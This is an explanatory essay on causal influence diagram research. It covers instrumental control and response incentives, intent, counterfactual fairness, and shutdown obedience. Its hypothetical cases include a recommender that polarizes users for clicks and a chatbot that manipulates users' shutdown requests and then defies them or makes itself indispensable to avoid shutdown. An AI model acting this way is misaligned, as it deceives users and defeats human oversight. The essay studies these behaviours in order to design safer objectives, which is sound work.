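# Sought and incidental control in AI agents: what causal definitions of incentive and intent can separate

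## Background: influence diagrams and the difference between intending and foreseeing

An AI agent often influences the people and things around it. A system that recommends posts can change its users' opinions, and a system that sets prices can change how busy a street is. Sought control is influence that an agent is optimized to obtain or chooses to obtain. Incidental control is influence that follows from an agent's actions without being a reason for them. An observer may find the two hard to tell apart, because the same action can produce the same influence in both cases. Since 2019, researchers at DeepMind, Oxford and elsewhere have tried to distinguish them with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of causes and effects in which some nodes represent an agent's decisions and others represent the utility it maximizes.

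### Ends, means and side effects

The distinction between sought and incidental control resembles an older one in moral philosophy, between what people intend and what they merely foresee. An effect of an action may be the person's end, which is what they ultimately want; a means, which they bring about because it leads to the end; or a side effect, which they foresee but which plays no part in why they act.

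Suppose Daniel drills into a wall at seven in the morning to put up a shelf, knowing that the noise will wake his neighbour. Waking her is a side effect. Now suppose there is no shelf, but her car is blocking his, and he drills to wake her so that she will move it. Waking her is now a means, and getting his car out is the end. The drilling wakes her in both cases, but Daniel's reason for it is different. If she were already awake, he would still drill to put up the shelf, but he would knock on her door instead if he only wanted her to move her car.

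Many moral views treat ends and means differently from side effects. The best-known example is the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it sometimes permits a person to cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end, even where it forbids causing the same harm as a means. The idea is usually credited to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if they use no more force than they need and do not intend the killing.

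A harm that is only a side effect still needs to be justified. The good must be in proportion to the harm, and the agent should look for less harmful ways of achieving that good. A doctor cannot justify treating the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that the death was only foreseen. An agent can also intend a harm without wanting it for its own sake. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life, for example, may regret the loss. Some philosophers deny that the distinction between intending and foreseeing has any moral weight.

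A version of the distinction can apply to machines without settling whether they have minds. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe goal-directed agents as systems that act, or behave as if they act, for reasons, meaning that consequences drive their behaviour. Their example is Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green and would probably leave it off if the grass needed no water. By the same reasoning, an agent that seeks an effect should change its behaviour once that effect is guaranteed, but it has no reason to do so when the guaranteed effect is merely incidental.

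### A diagram for a bakery

A small example introduces the notation. At four each afternoon, a program at a bakery prices the remaining loaves at £3 or £2. The program can observe whether it is raining, which happens on 40% of afternoons. The price and the weather determine how many customers come, and each customer buys one loaf. The program's objective is to maximize takings. Half of the customers come by car and park in a side street, which makes it hard for residents to find a space.

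The price is a decision node and the takings are a utility node. Weather, customers and parked cars are chance nodes (later papers call them structure nodes). Arrows run from causes to their direct effects:

- weather → customers
- price → customers
- price → takings
- customers → takings
- customers → parked cars

Another arrow, from weather to price, is an information link, meaning that the program has the weather as an input when it sets the price. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) draw decisions as rectangles, utilities as octagons and information links as dotted arrows. Later papers usually draw utilities as diamonds.

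| Weather | Price | Customers | Takings | Parked cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (60%) | £3 | 30 | £90 | 15 |
| Dry (60%) | £2 | 36 | £72 | 18 |
| Rain (40%) | £3 | 10 | £30 | 5 |
| Rain (40%) | £2 | 24 | £48 | 12 |

A policy is the rule an agent uses to make a decision from what it observes. Without randomness, the program has four possible policies: always charge £3, always charge £2, cut the price only in rain, or cut it only in dry weather. A policy is optimal if no other policy yields more expected utility, which here means average takings. Cutting the price only in rain is optimal because it yields 0.6 × £90 + 0.4 × £48 = £73.20, compared with £66.00 for always charging £3, £62.40 for always charging £2, and £55.20 for cutting the price only in dry weather.

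Under this policy, on a wet afternoon, there are 12 cars in the side street instead of 5, and 24 customers come instead of 10. The program influences both numbers, but the table alone does not show which of them is useful to it.

### What a structural model adds

Probabilities are enough to find the best policy, but not always enough to work out what would have happened had something been different. Suppose a regular customer buys a loaf on half of all wet afternoons, whichever price the bakery charges. She may have errands nearby on half of those days and not care about the price. Or she may be short of money on half of them and buy only at £2, and distrust cheap bread on the rest and buy only at £3. She buys half the time at either price in both cases, so varying the price from day to day would never show which is true. But if she bought a loaf today at £2, she would also have bought one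 at £3 in the first case and would not have in the second.

A structural causal influence model lets us answer counterfactual questions by specifying how variables are determined. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives every node except the decision a function that determines its value from its direct causes and its own background, or exogenous, variable. All the randomness comes from these exogenous variables. They keep their values when we move from the actual situation to a hypothetical one, so we are comparing two versions of the same situation. The decision has no function until the agent selects a policy. The policy then serves as that function, which gives us an ordinary structural causal model that we can use to calculate counterfactuals.

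In the bakery without the awkward regular, the function for takings is price times the number of customers. The table gives the function for customers, and the weather is the only source of chance.

### Interventions

An intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(X = x)$, sets the variable $X$ to a chosen value $x$ and disconnects it from its usual causes. It can change variables downstream of $X$ but not those upstream.

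Setting a variable's value differs from observing it. Under the optimal policy, the bakery's program discounts only when it rains, so an observer would see 24 customers on every £2 afternoon and 30 on every £3 afternoon, and might conclude that discounts drive people away. If the owner overrides the program and charges £2 every day, the average is 0.6 × 36 + 0.4 × 24 = 31.2 customers. If she charges £3 every day, it is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22, so the discount brings in about nine more people a day on average.

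The same operation works on a variable that is not a decision. Suppose a coach company guarantees exactly 30 customers each afternoon, whatever the price or the weather. This is $\mathrm{do}(\text{customers} = 30)$. If the program keeps its old policy, it takes £90 when dry and £60 in rain, an average of £78. If it could adapt its policy to the guarantee in advance, it would stop discounting and take £90 every day, £12 more on average. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of intervention in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, according to whether the agent can adapt its policy.

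### Nested counterfactuals

The discount affects takings by lowering what each customer pays and by raising the number of customers. To isolate the second effect, we need a nested counterfactual, which is the utility that would result if one variable took the value it would have had under another decision while everything else followed the actual decision.

Take a wet afternoon. The program charges £2, 24 people come, and the takings are £48. First calculate how many would have come at £3, which is 10. Then put that number into the function for takings while leaving the price at £2. The result is 10 × £2 = £20. In symbols this is $U_{C_d}$, where $U$ is the takings, $C$ the customers and $d$ the alternative price of £3. The full set of combinations for a wet afternoon is:

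| | Customers as at £3 (10) | Customers as at £2 (24) |
|---|---|---|
| **Each pays £3** | £30 | £72 |
| **Each pays £2** | £20 | £48 |

The two real decisions would bring in £30 and £48. The other two cells are nested counterfactuals, because in each the customers respond to one price and pay another.

The same comparison can be made for the parked cars. At £3 there would have been 5 of them instead of 12. If the number of cars is changed to 5 and everything else stays as it was, the takings are still £48, because no arrow leads from the cars to the takings. So on a wet afternoon the discount adds £28 to the takings through its effect on customers and nothing through its effect on parking. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) bases its proposed definition of sought control, the instrumental control incentive, on this comparison.

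Everitt, Fox and colleagues offer a more intuitive reading, in which the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other through every other route. If the first copy affects utility, then influencing that variable matters to the agent. The bakery could roughly reproduce this setup by putting one price on a sign in the window and charging another at the till.

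Most decisions do not divide so neatly. Calculations of this type also use nested counterfactuals, which combine what happens under one decision with what would have happened under another, and nobody can observe both. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, acknowledges the criticism that such quantities rest on assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle. We can stipulate the functions in a worked example, but anyone applying the calculation to a deployed system has to defend the functions they assume.

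### Incentives and intentions

An incentive is a property of an objective and an environment taken together. In the bakery, any program that maximizes takings has an incentive to influence the number of customers, and we can work this out before anyone has written the program. The incentive disappears if we reward the program for the price per loaf instead, or if the bakery moves to a village where the same people buy bread whatever it costs. Carey and Langlois's 2020 paper gives the example of pilots, who all have an incentive to reach a safe altitude, although a safe altitude for a helicopter is not safe for an aeroplane.

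This makes incentives convenient for studying AI systems, because the analysis requires no knowledge of their inner workings. It does assume that the system is good enough at its task to find what helps. A badly trained pricing program, for example, might never discover that discounts work in the rain. Carey and colleagues accept that the resulting predictions are imperfect.

An intention belongs to a particular agent with its own beliefs and a particular policy. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) equates the intention behind a decision with the agent's reasons for making it. Its formal test uses the same kind of causal model as an incentive analysis, but the model represents the world as the agent believes it to be rather than as it is.

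Either incentive or intention can be present without the other. Suppose the owner, Ruth, sets the prices herself and also wants to maximize takings. She discounts on wet days because she wrongly believes that the council will fine her if she doesn't. Her situation gives her an incentive to draw in customers, but that is not why she cuts the price. Ruth also hangs a horseshoe over the door, intending to attract customers. There is no incentive to use the horseshoe, because it has no effect on anyone.

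Ward and colleagues use a case from the philosophical literature. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because his causal model wrongly treated the pedestrian and his uncle as two people.

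Finding an incentive for control is reason to expect a capable system to seek it, but does not show that any particular system does. Finding intent would be stronger evidence, but it requires access to the agent's beliefs or a way to infer them from its behaviour.

### Where the framework came from

Ronald Howard, James Matheson and others developed influence diagrams for decision analysis in the 1970s and 1980s. An ordinary influence diagram represents the effects of decisions but not, in general, the effects of changing anything else. Judea Pearl's structural causal models can represent those other changes as interventions, and they also support counterfactuals. In 2002, Philip Dawid proposed a hybrid of influence diagrams and structural causal models.

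Carey traces the use of influence diagrams in AI safety to conversations with Tom Everitt in Oxford in 2019 about whether Pearl's models might help with the field's problems. Everitt's paper with Ortega appeared the same year. Influence diagrams had been used to advise decision-makers, but the paper used them to predict what a system would have an incentive to observe or control. Its account of control was too broad because it covered anything the agent would benefit from controlling, including things it could not affect. Under that account, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately. The 2020 paper restricted the idea to variables that the decision can affect, and the 2021 paper merged the two lines of work and introduced the name "instrumental control incentive". Carey's thesis later added a separate concept for influence that an agent exerts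 whether or not that influence is useful to it. The work on intent began separately, with a definition that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018 with moral responsibility in mind. Ward and colleagues revised the definition and applied it to trained AI systems.

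## A recommender that shifts its users' opinions: the instrumental control incentive

A content recommender chooses which posts to show a user, and its objective is to maximize clicks. Everitt and colleagues used this as their safety example in 2021. The designers want the posts to suit the user's interests, but they don't want the recommender to polarize him so that he clicks more. Stuart Russell, whom Carey and colleagues quote, had warned that a learning system could increase its clicks by making people more predictable, because it would then be easier to pick posts they would click on.

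In the causal influence diagram, the choice of posts is the decision and the number of clicks is the utility. The recommender has a model of the user's original opinions when it chooses. The other arrows are:

- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts → influenced opinions
- posts → clicks
- influenced opinions → clicks

Suppose the recommender can show either a calm post or an outrage post. The calm post gets 6 clicks over the session, whatever the user thinks. The outrage post gets 4, plus 3 more if the user is polarized. The outrage post always polarizes the user, and the calm post doesn't change his opinion.

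| | Opinion unchanged | Opinion polarized |
|---|---|---|
| **Calm post** | 6 | 6 |
| **Outrage post** | 4 | 7 |

If the user starts out unpolarized, the recommender can get 6 clicks with the calm post or 7 with the outrage post, so the outrage post is optimal. The outrage post also changes the user's opinion. A definition of sought control should let us determine whether that change is part of what makes the post optimal.

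### Value of control

The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues asked which variables an agent would benefit from controlling if it had the power to. They called this an intervention incentive. It is present on a variable $X$ when

$$\max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{g^X}] > \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U],$$

where $\pi$ is a policy and $g^X$ is any new rule for determining $X$. The left side is the best the agent could do if it chose both its policy and the rule for $X$, and the right side is the best it can do with its policy alone. Decision analysts call the difference the value of control. Carey illustrates it with a player who wins 1 for correctly guessing how a hidden fair coin has landed. The player can expect 0.5, but would always win if he could also set the coin, so the value of control is 0.5.

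But the player's guess has no effect on the coin, and the same problem arises with the recommender. Suppose the user's train is delayed on 10% of days, and on those days he clicks twice as much. Showing the outrage post gets 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 14 = 7.7 clicks on average. If the recommender could also delay the train every day, it would get 14. The value of controlling the train is therefore 6.3 clicks, even though no choice of posts can delay it. Carey and colleagues illustrated this fault with the chess program and its opponent's resignation.

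The 2019 definition also covers variables that would improve the agent's information. One of its examples is a system that recommends how much a person should eat, using steps counted by a fitness tracker. Better tracker software would help the system by making the step count more accurate, but the software counts the steps before the system makes a recommendation.

Everitt and colleagues knew that their definition included variables an agent can't influence, just as we may wish gravity were weaker but can do little about it. They thought such variables were still worth considering, because a diagram only approximates reality and an agent may find a way to influence them that its designers overlooked. For example, the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to change its own reward. Value of control is useful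 for listing what might need protection, but it doesn't identify the purpose of an agent's decision.

It can also miss influence that the agent does use. In the table above, the recommender already gets the best outcome, 7 clicks, by showing the outrage post. Setting the user's opinion directly would add no clicks, so the value of controlling his opinion is zero.

### From control incentive to instrumental control incentive

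Carey and colleagues repaired the definition by asking both whether changing a variable would affect the agent's utility and whether the agent's decision can change that variable. In their example, a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test is deciding whether to put a lecture online. She would like to prevent the students from falling ill, but her decision doesn't affect that. It does affect attendance, which affects the test results. The lecturer therefore has what the 2020 paper calls a control incentive on attendance, but not on illness.

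The formula uses the nested counterfactual from the bakery example, now written $U_{X_d}$, where $X_d$ is the value that $X$ would have under decision $d$. In the 2021 version, there is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ in a decision context $\mathrm{pa}^D$, meaning a particular set of observations, if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D].$$

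For a user who is not yet polarized, the optimal policy shows the outrage post and earns 7. Let $d$ be the calm post, which would have left his opinion unchanged. If the recommender showed the outrage post but his opinion stayed as it would have been under $d$, it would earn 4. Since 4 differs from 7, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

There is no incentive in the context where the user was already polarized before the session began. The outrage post is still optimal at 7, but he would have been polarized after a calm post too, so giving him the opinion he would have had under the calm post makes no difference. Carey and colleagues' 2020 definition requires a difference in at least one context that can occur, whereas the 2021 definition defines the incentive for a particular context.

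Statisticians call the left side of the formula minus the right side a natural indirect effect. They use it in mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the rest. If the recommender switched from the outrage post to the calm post, it would get 1 fewer click in total. If only the opinion switched and the recommender still showed the outrage post, it would get 3 fewer. The indirect effect is larger than the total effect because the calm post appeals more to an unpolarized user, which makes up for most of the loss.

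The formula requires only a difference in utility, so the incentive also covers effects that lower utility, and effects that raise it even if the agent would have made the same decision without them.

The 2020 text requires that "an alternative decision" $d$ exists for which the two sides differ. The 2021 text doesn't specify whether the formula must hold for some decision $d$ or for all of them, and Carey's thesis keeps this wording. The formula cannot hold for all decisions, because one of them is the decision the agent actually makes, and comparing that decision with itself never produces a difference.

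Whether there is an incentive can also depend on whether $d$ may vary from one optimal policy to another. Suppose the recommender has only two posts, one for a new bypass and one against it. The user adopts the view of whichever post he sees, and he clicks 7 times if the post matches his view and 4 times if it does not. Always showing the post in favour and always showing the post against are both optimal. If the same $d$ must work for both policies, there is no incentive, because either choice of $d$ is the actual decision under one of them. If we choose $d$ separately for each policy, the comparison is 4 clicks against 7 in both cases, and the incentive is present. The recommender gets more clicks by shaping the user's opinion whichever post it shows, so the 2020 wording gives the better answer.

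The name changed after a critique by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, *Counterfactual Control Incentives*. In reply, the team behind the definition agreed that an agent could still influence a variable on which it had no control incentive, as a side effect of pursuing its objective. They added "instrumental" to make clear that the concept did not cover such influence.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

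The incentive to control the user's opinion depends on posts affecting opinions and on opinions affecting clicks. Designers can do little about how posts affect readers, but they choose the recommender's objective. Carey and colleagues therefore proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks a model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for the user's actual clicks.

With an unpolarized user, the predicted clicks are 6 for the calm post and 4 for the outrage post, so the calm post is now optimal. If we replace the user's later opinion with the one he would have had after the outrage post, the reward is still 6, because the prediction does not use his later opinion. The instrumental control incentive has disappeared, and it would be absent for any numbers in the table.

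A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post describes a case in which this makes a large difference. A recommender plans a sequence of five posts, and the user leaves as soon as he declines one. He has a 50% chance of accepting each post about cats. He has a 40% chance of accepting a first post about pandas, but reading it changes his opinion of pandas so much that he accepts the other four. Five cat posts earn about 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts earn 2, so a recommender that maximizes actual clicks shows pandas. If it has to assume that the user's opinion of pandas never changes, it predicts 0.66 clicks for them and shows cats.

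The prediction must not include the effect it is supposed to leave out. For example, a model trained on people who had already seen many outrage posts might predict 7 clicks for another one. Carey and colleagues suggested either assuming that posts do not affect one another or training the model on users who had each seen a single post. The same commenter objects that the assumption is false in practice, and that using one post per user would leave much less data and could make the recommendations considerably worse.

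Carey's thesis revises the proposal so that the recommender is rewarded for the clicks the user would have made if he had first seen inert posts, which do not change anyone's preferences. This objective can still take account of changes in opinion that would have happened anyway. Designers cannot observe these hypothetical clicks, but Carey cites work showing that, under certain assumptions, they can infer them from gradual changes in a user's behaviour. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) develop the idea into a general method and test it in training.

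### What a diagram can rule out

The diagram alone shows that the redesign removes the instrumental control incentive on users' opinions. Such an incentive on a variable is possible only if a directed path, which follows the arrows, leads from the decision through that variable to a utility node. The variable may also be the utility node itself, so the original recommender trivially has an incentive to influence clicks. In the original diagram, the path posts → influenced opinions → clicks meets this criterion. In the redesigned diagram, no arrow leads from the influenced opinions to the reward, so the criterion is not met.

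The criterion is sound, meaning that without such a path there is never an incentive. If there is no path through $X$, either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect utility. If the decision cannot affect $X$, $X$ has the same value under every decision, so replacing it with $X_d$ changes nothing. If $X$ cannot affect utility, replacing it leaves utility unchanged. In both cases, the two sides of the formula are equal.

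The criterion is also complete, meaning that whenever such a path exists, some model with that diagram contains the incentive. To prove this, Carey and colleagues construct a model in which every variable is 0 or 1. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal decision is 1, which yields a utility of 1. If $X$ is instead given the value it would have had under a decision of 0, that 0 is copied along the rest of the path and utility falls to 0, so the incentive is present.

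The proof shows that at least one model with this diagram has the incentive, but others may not. We can see this by varying how many extra clicks the outrage post earns from a polarized user. The last two columns give the recommender's actual clicks and the clicks it would get if the user instead had the opinion that the other post would have produced.

| Extra clicks | Optimal post | Clicks | Clicks with the other opinion | Incentive? |
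|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | 6 | 6 | No |
| 2 | Calm | 6 | 6 | No |
| 2 | Outrage (equally good) | 6 | 4 | No |
| 3 | Outrage | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| 30 | Outrage | 34 | 4 | Yes |

With 2 extra clicks, both posts are optimal, and the incentive is absent because the definition requires a difference under every optimal policy. With 3 or 30 extra clicks, the incentive is present. The diagram is the same in every case, so it doesn't show that the recommender would lose ten times as many clicks in the last row as in the row above. Carey acknowledges that the criterion can rule an incentive out but otherwise shows only that the diagram permits one, and that it doesn't measure the incentive's strength.

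He leaves open how often an incentive is present when the diagram permits it, but suggests that a general result might be provable. The example gives some reason to expect that it usually is present. The entry in the first row is "no" only because polarized users click on the calm post exactly as often as everyone else. If they clicked 5.9 times instead of 6, the incentive would be present there too. The calm post would still be optimal, and the recommender would have a slight reason to leave the user's opinion alone. Designers who learn only that the incentive is present do not know whether the recommender benefits from changing opinions or from preserving them, or whether the benefit is large enough to matter.

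The criterion is still useful because it requires no numbers. Designers often know which variables their objective depends on long before they can estimate the size of any effect, and they can then remove the incentive by breaking the path at either end. Everitt and colleagues (2019) discuss a question-answering system that is rewarded when its answers prove correct. If people trust it, a prediction that a company will go bankrupt might frighten investors and cause the bankruptcy. Armstrong had proposed tossing a biased coin after each question. If it lands heads, people read the answer but the reward is zero, and if it lands tails, nobody reads the answer and the system is rewarded for accuracy. By the 2019 definition, the system still has an incentive to influence the world on tails, although it has no means of doing so. By the 2021 definition, there is no incentive in either case, because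 at least one arrow on the path is always missing.

Value of control requires a path from the variable to utility, after removing any arrows that carry useless information to the decision. The instrumental control incentive also requires a path from the decision to the variable. *Incentives from a Causal Perspective* describes the instrumental control incentive as a refinement of value of control, limited to what the agent is both able and willing to control. Any diagram that permits an instrumental control incentive on a variable also permits value of control, but a particular model can have the first without the second. The recommender, for example, has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion even though the value of controlling it is zero.

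### Effects that do not feed into utility

Suppose that outrage posts also keep the user awake at night, and that his sleep has no effect on clicks during the session. Every optimal policy makes him sleep less but, as with the parked cars at the bakery, there is no path from his sleep to utility. Under the definition, the lost sleep is therefore incidental, however large or predictable the loss is. If the objective were to maximize clicks over a whole week, and tired people clicked more the next day, there would be such a path.

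After the redesign, the recommender no longer benefits from changing the user's opinion but may change it anyway, as with his sleep. If the outrage post earned 8 clicks even from people whose opinions it had not changed, the redesigned recommender would show it and the user would still become polarized. The commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post similarly points out that if every available post changes the user's opinion, no objective will prevent the change.

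Armstrong and Gorman's own objection concerns variables that change together. In their example, a mobile game matches a new player against a skilled opponent who has an expensive sword. The player loses, concludes that the sword was responsible, and buys one. The designers could calculate predicted purchases from the player's original ranking of the swords, but the match also teaches the player about the game, which affects what he buys. Armstrong and Gorman worry that if his knowledge and his ranking are correlated, the system may learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the ranking. Carey and colleagues had similarly warned in 2020 that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can serve as a proxy for it.

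The same problem arises in the recommender if the 3 extra clicks come from anger, and outrage posts always make the user both angry and polarized. Suppose the designers base the predicted clicks on his original opinions but forget about his anger. The outrage post is again worth 7 and the calm post 6, so the recommender still polarizes him. Under the definition, his anger now counts as sought and his polarization as incidental. That seems to describe correctly what the recommender is optimized for, since it would do just as well if it could make him angry without changing his opinions, but he still ends up polarized. The designers could also base the prediction on his original mood, but as the commenter points out, each variable they treat this way makes the system less able to maximize the outcome they wanted.

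## A grade predictor and a shutdown button: the response incentive

The recommender affects its user's opinions, but the user's original opinions can also determine which post the recommender shows. The response incentive describes this second influence. It is present on a variable when every optimal policy would decide differently under some change to that variable.

Carey illustrates it with a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades when deciding whom to admit. The university wants accurate predictions, but it doesn't want the model to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender. The predicted grade is the decision and its accuracy is the utility. The model has two inputs, the applicant's gender and high school, so information links run from both to the predicted grade. The other arrows are:

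- race → high school
- high school → education
- education → grade
- grade → accuracy
- predicted grade → accuracy

In this example, gender has no effect on grades. Suppose there are two schools and two racial groups of equal size, and the model predicts either a high or a low grade.

| School | Share of group A | Share of group B | Students who get a high grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 75% | 25% | 80% |
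| Park | 25% | 75% | 30% |

Half of the applicants come from Hill and half from Park. The optimal policy is to predict a high grade for everyone from Hill and a low grade for everyone from Park, which is right for 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 70% = 75% of applicants.

This policy never uses race directly, but race can still change its predictions. Suppose a quarter of students would go to Hill whatever their race, a quarter would go to Park whatever their race, and half would go to Hill if they were in group A and Park if they were in group B. Ben is in group B and went to Park, so the policy predicts a low grade for him. He must belong to one of the last two sets of students, so there is a two-thirds chance that he would have gone to Hill if he had been in group A, and the policy would then have predicted a high grade.

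### The definition

In the 2020 definition by Carey and colleagues, a policy responds to a variable $X$ if there is some value $x$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables for which

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

Here $D$ is the decision the policy makes and $D_x$ is the decision it would make if $X$ were set to $x$. There is a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to $X$. The agent chooses its policy before $X$ is changed, so it cannot adapt the policy to the change. The grade predictor has only one optimal policy, which responds to race, as Ben's case shows, but not to gender.

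The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues used a different concept, the observation incentive, which is present when an agent could get more utility by observing a variable before it decides. Carey and colleagues objected that a pilot would have an observation incentive on altitude even if the altimeter were broken beyond repair. The pilot would like to know the altitude but has no way to respond to it. Conversely, the grade predictor has no observation incentive on race, but its predictions still respond to race. Adding race as an input would not improve its accuracy because it already has the school as an input.

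### Finding a response incentive in a diagram

An optimal policy has to respond to a variable only if the variable affects some input that the agent needs. The graphical test therefore starts by finding the inputs that could be useful. An observation $W$ is requisite unless

$$W \perp U^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{W\},$$

where $U^D$ stands for the utility nodes that the decision can affect and $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ for everything the agent observes. The symbol $\perp$ means that the diagram allows no information to pass from $W$ to those utility nodes once we know the decision and the other observations.

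Information can pass along a path whichever way the arrows point. A variable we already know blocks the path, unless two arrows on the path point into that variable. In that case, information passes only if we know the variable or something it affects.

To test gender, we take the high school and the predicted grade as known. The predicted grade blocks the path gender → predicted grade → accuracy. A longer path is gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → accuracy. Two arrows meet at the predicted grade, so knowing it would open this path, but knowing the high school keeps it blocked. Gender is therefore nonrequisite. To test the high school, we take gender and the predicted grade as known. Neither blocks the path high school → education → grade → accuracy, so the high school is requisite.

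The next step is to delete the information links from all nonrequisite observations, which leaves the diagram's minimal reduction. In this example, the only link deleted is the one from gender to the predicted grade. A diagram permits a response incentive on a variable if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from that variable to the decision. The path race → high school → predicted grade meets this criterion, so the diagram permits a response incentive on race and on high school. It permits none on gender, whose only link was deleted, and none on education or the grade itself, because neither affects the prediction.

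Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that this criterion is sound and complete. It is sound because there is always an optimal policy that ignores the nonrequisite observations, and a variable with no path to the decision in the minimal reduction cannot affect that policy. To prove completeness, they construct a model in which the path carries useful information, so every optimal policy must use it. As with the instrumental control incentive, the diagram can rule out a response incentive but cannot show that one is present. For example, if 60% of Park's students got high grades, the model would predict a high grade for everyone, and the response incentive on race would disappear.

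### Removing the high school

The criterion suggests that the university should stop giving the model the applicant's high school. Race then has no path to the prediction, so there can be no response incentive on race. But the model can no longer usefully distinguish between applicants. Since 55% of them get high grades, the best it can do is predict a high grade for everyone, and its accuracy falls from 75% to 55%.

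The change also makes race useful for predicting grades, which it was not before. Among students in group A, 67.5% get high grades, compared with 42.5% in group B. If the model could observe race, it would predict high grades for group A and low grades for group B, and be right 62.5% of the time. The university therefore has to be careful about any other input that race affects. If it replaced the high school with a postcode, and postcodes helped to predict which school people had attended, the path race → postcode → predicted grade could restore the response incentive.

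### Counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a decision is counterfactually fair if changing a person's sensitive attribute, such as race, would not have changed the probability of any decision about them. In symbols, a policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute $A$ if

$$P_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathrm{pa}^D, a) = P_\pi(D = d \mid \mathrm{pa}^D, a)$$

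for every decision $d$, every possible alternative value $a'$, and every combination of observations and actual attribute $a$ that can occur. The original grade predictor fails this test for Ben. The probability of a high prediction is 0 as things are, but would be two-thirds if he had been in group A.

Carey and colleagues proved that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if there is a response incentive on it. Kusner and colleagues had already shown that unfairness is possible only if the attribute is a cause of the decision, directly or indirectly. In the original diagram, race and gender are both causes of the decision, but only race can have a response incentive.

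Without a response incentive, at least one optimal policy is fair, but others may not be. Suppose exactly half of the men and half of the women at a third school get high grades. A model that predicted high grades for the men and low grades for the women would be right as often as any other, so it could be optimal and still discriminate.

Some researchers think counterfactual fairness counts too many decisions as unfair. Carey recounts how the University of California, Berkeley, rejected a larger share of women than men because women more often applied to departments that admitted fewer people. Silvia Chiappa argues that the university did not treat women unfairly in this case, and that we should consider only the effects of gender along unfair paths. Someone could similarly argue that high school is a legitimate basis for predicting grades.

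Carey and colleagues suggest a test that does not require classifying the paths. Under this test, a system has an incentive to be unfair only if it has both a response incentive and an observation incentive on the same attribute. The grade predictor passes with or without the high school, because it has only a response incentive on race with it and only an observation incentive without it. Ben still gets a low prediction that he might have avoided if he had been in group A, so anyone who objects to that will find the test too lenient.

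### A shutdown button

*Incentives from a Causal Perspective* notes that people don't want a grade predictor to respond to a sensitive attribute such as race, but do want an AI system to respond to a command such as the press of a shutdown button. A response incentive on the button means that pressing it can affect what the agent does.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a chatbot trained to maximize the time a person spends talking to it. Half of its users value the conversation and half would be better off without it. The bot can see a user's request to continue or stop, and then decides whether to shut down.

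If the bot's utility is the length of the conversation, the request is of no use to it, because staying on produces a longer conversation whatever the user asks. The request is therefore nonrequisite, the minimal reduction omits it, and there is no response incentive. If the bot's utility is instead the user's own, the request is useful because it provides information about what the user values.

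But responding to a request is not the same as obeying it. In Carey and Everitt's model, the bot can manipulate its users so that those who value the conversation ask it to stop and the others ask it to continue. Continuing is worth 1 to a user who values the conversation and −1 to one who does not, and shutting down is worth 0. The average values are:

| | Obeys the request | Does the opposite | Always stays on |
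|---|---|---|---|
| **Does not manipulate** | ½ | −½ | 0 |
| **Manipulates** | −½ | ½ | 0 |

One optimal policy leaves the users alone and obeys them, while the other manipulates them and then does the opposite of what they ask. Both respond to the request, so there is a response incentive, but only the first gives the users control over the bot. Carey and Everitt therefore define obedience separately, as shutting down with certainty whenever the bot receives a request to stop, even if an outside intervention produces that request.

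Even an obedient agent can avoid being shut down by influencing whether anyone wants to press the button. It could, for example, make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would do serious harm. Carey and Everitt rule this out by also requiring that shutting the agent down never leaves people worse off on average than a neutral level.

### Responding and controlling

A response incentive alone cannot show that an agent seeks control. The grade predictor responds to race but has no influence over it. In a diagram with one decision, no variable can have both a response incentive and an instrumental control incentive. A response incentive requires the variable to be a cause of the decision, while an instrumental control incentive requires it to be an effect, and causal influence diagrams do not allow such loops.

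The two recommenders from the previous section show that a system can have either incentive without the other. Suppose some users are already polarized when the session begins. The original recommender still shows everyone the outrage post, so it has no response incentive on original opinions, though it does have an instrumental control incentive on later ones. The redesigned recommender is rewarded for predicted clicks, so it shows the outrage post to polarized users and the calm post to everyone else. It has a response incentive on original opinions but no instrumental control incentive on later ones. If we looked only for a response incentive, we would flag the redesigned recommender and miss the one with an incentive to control users' later opinions.

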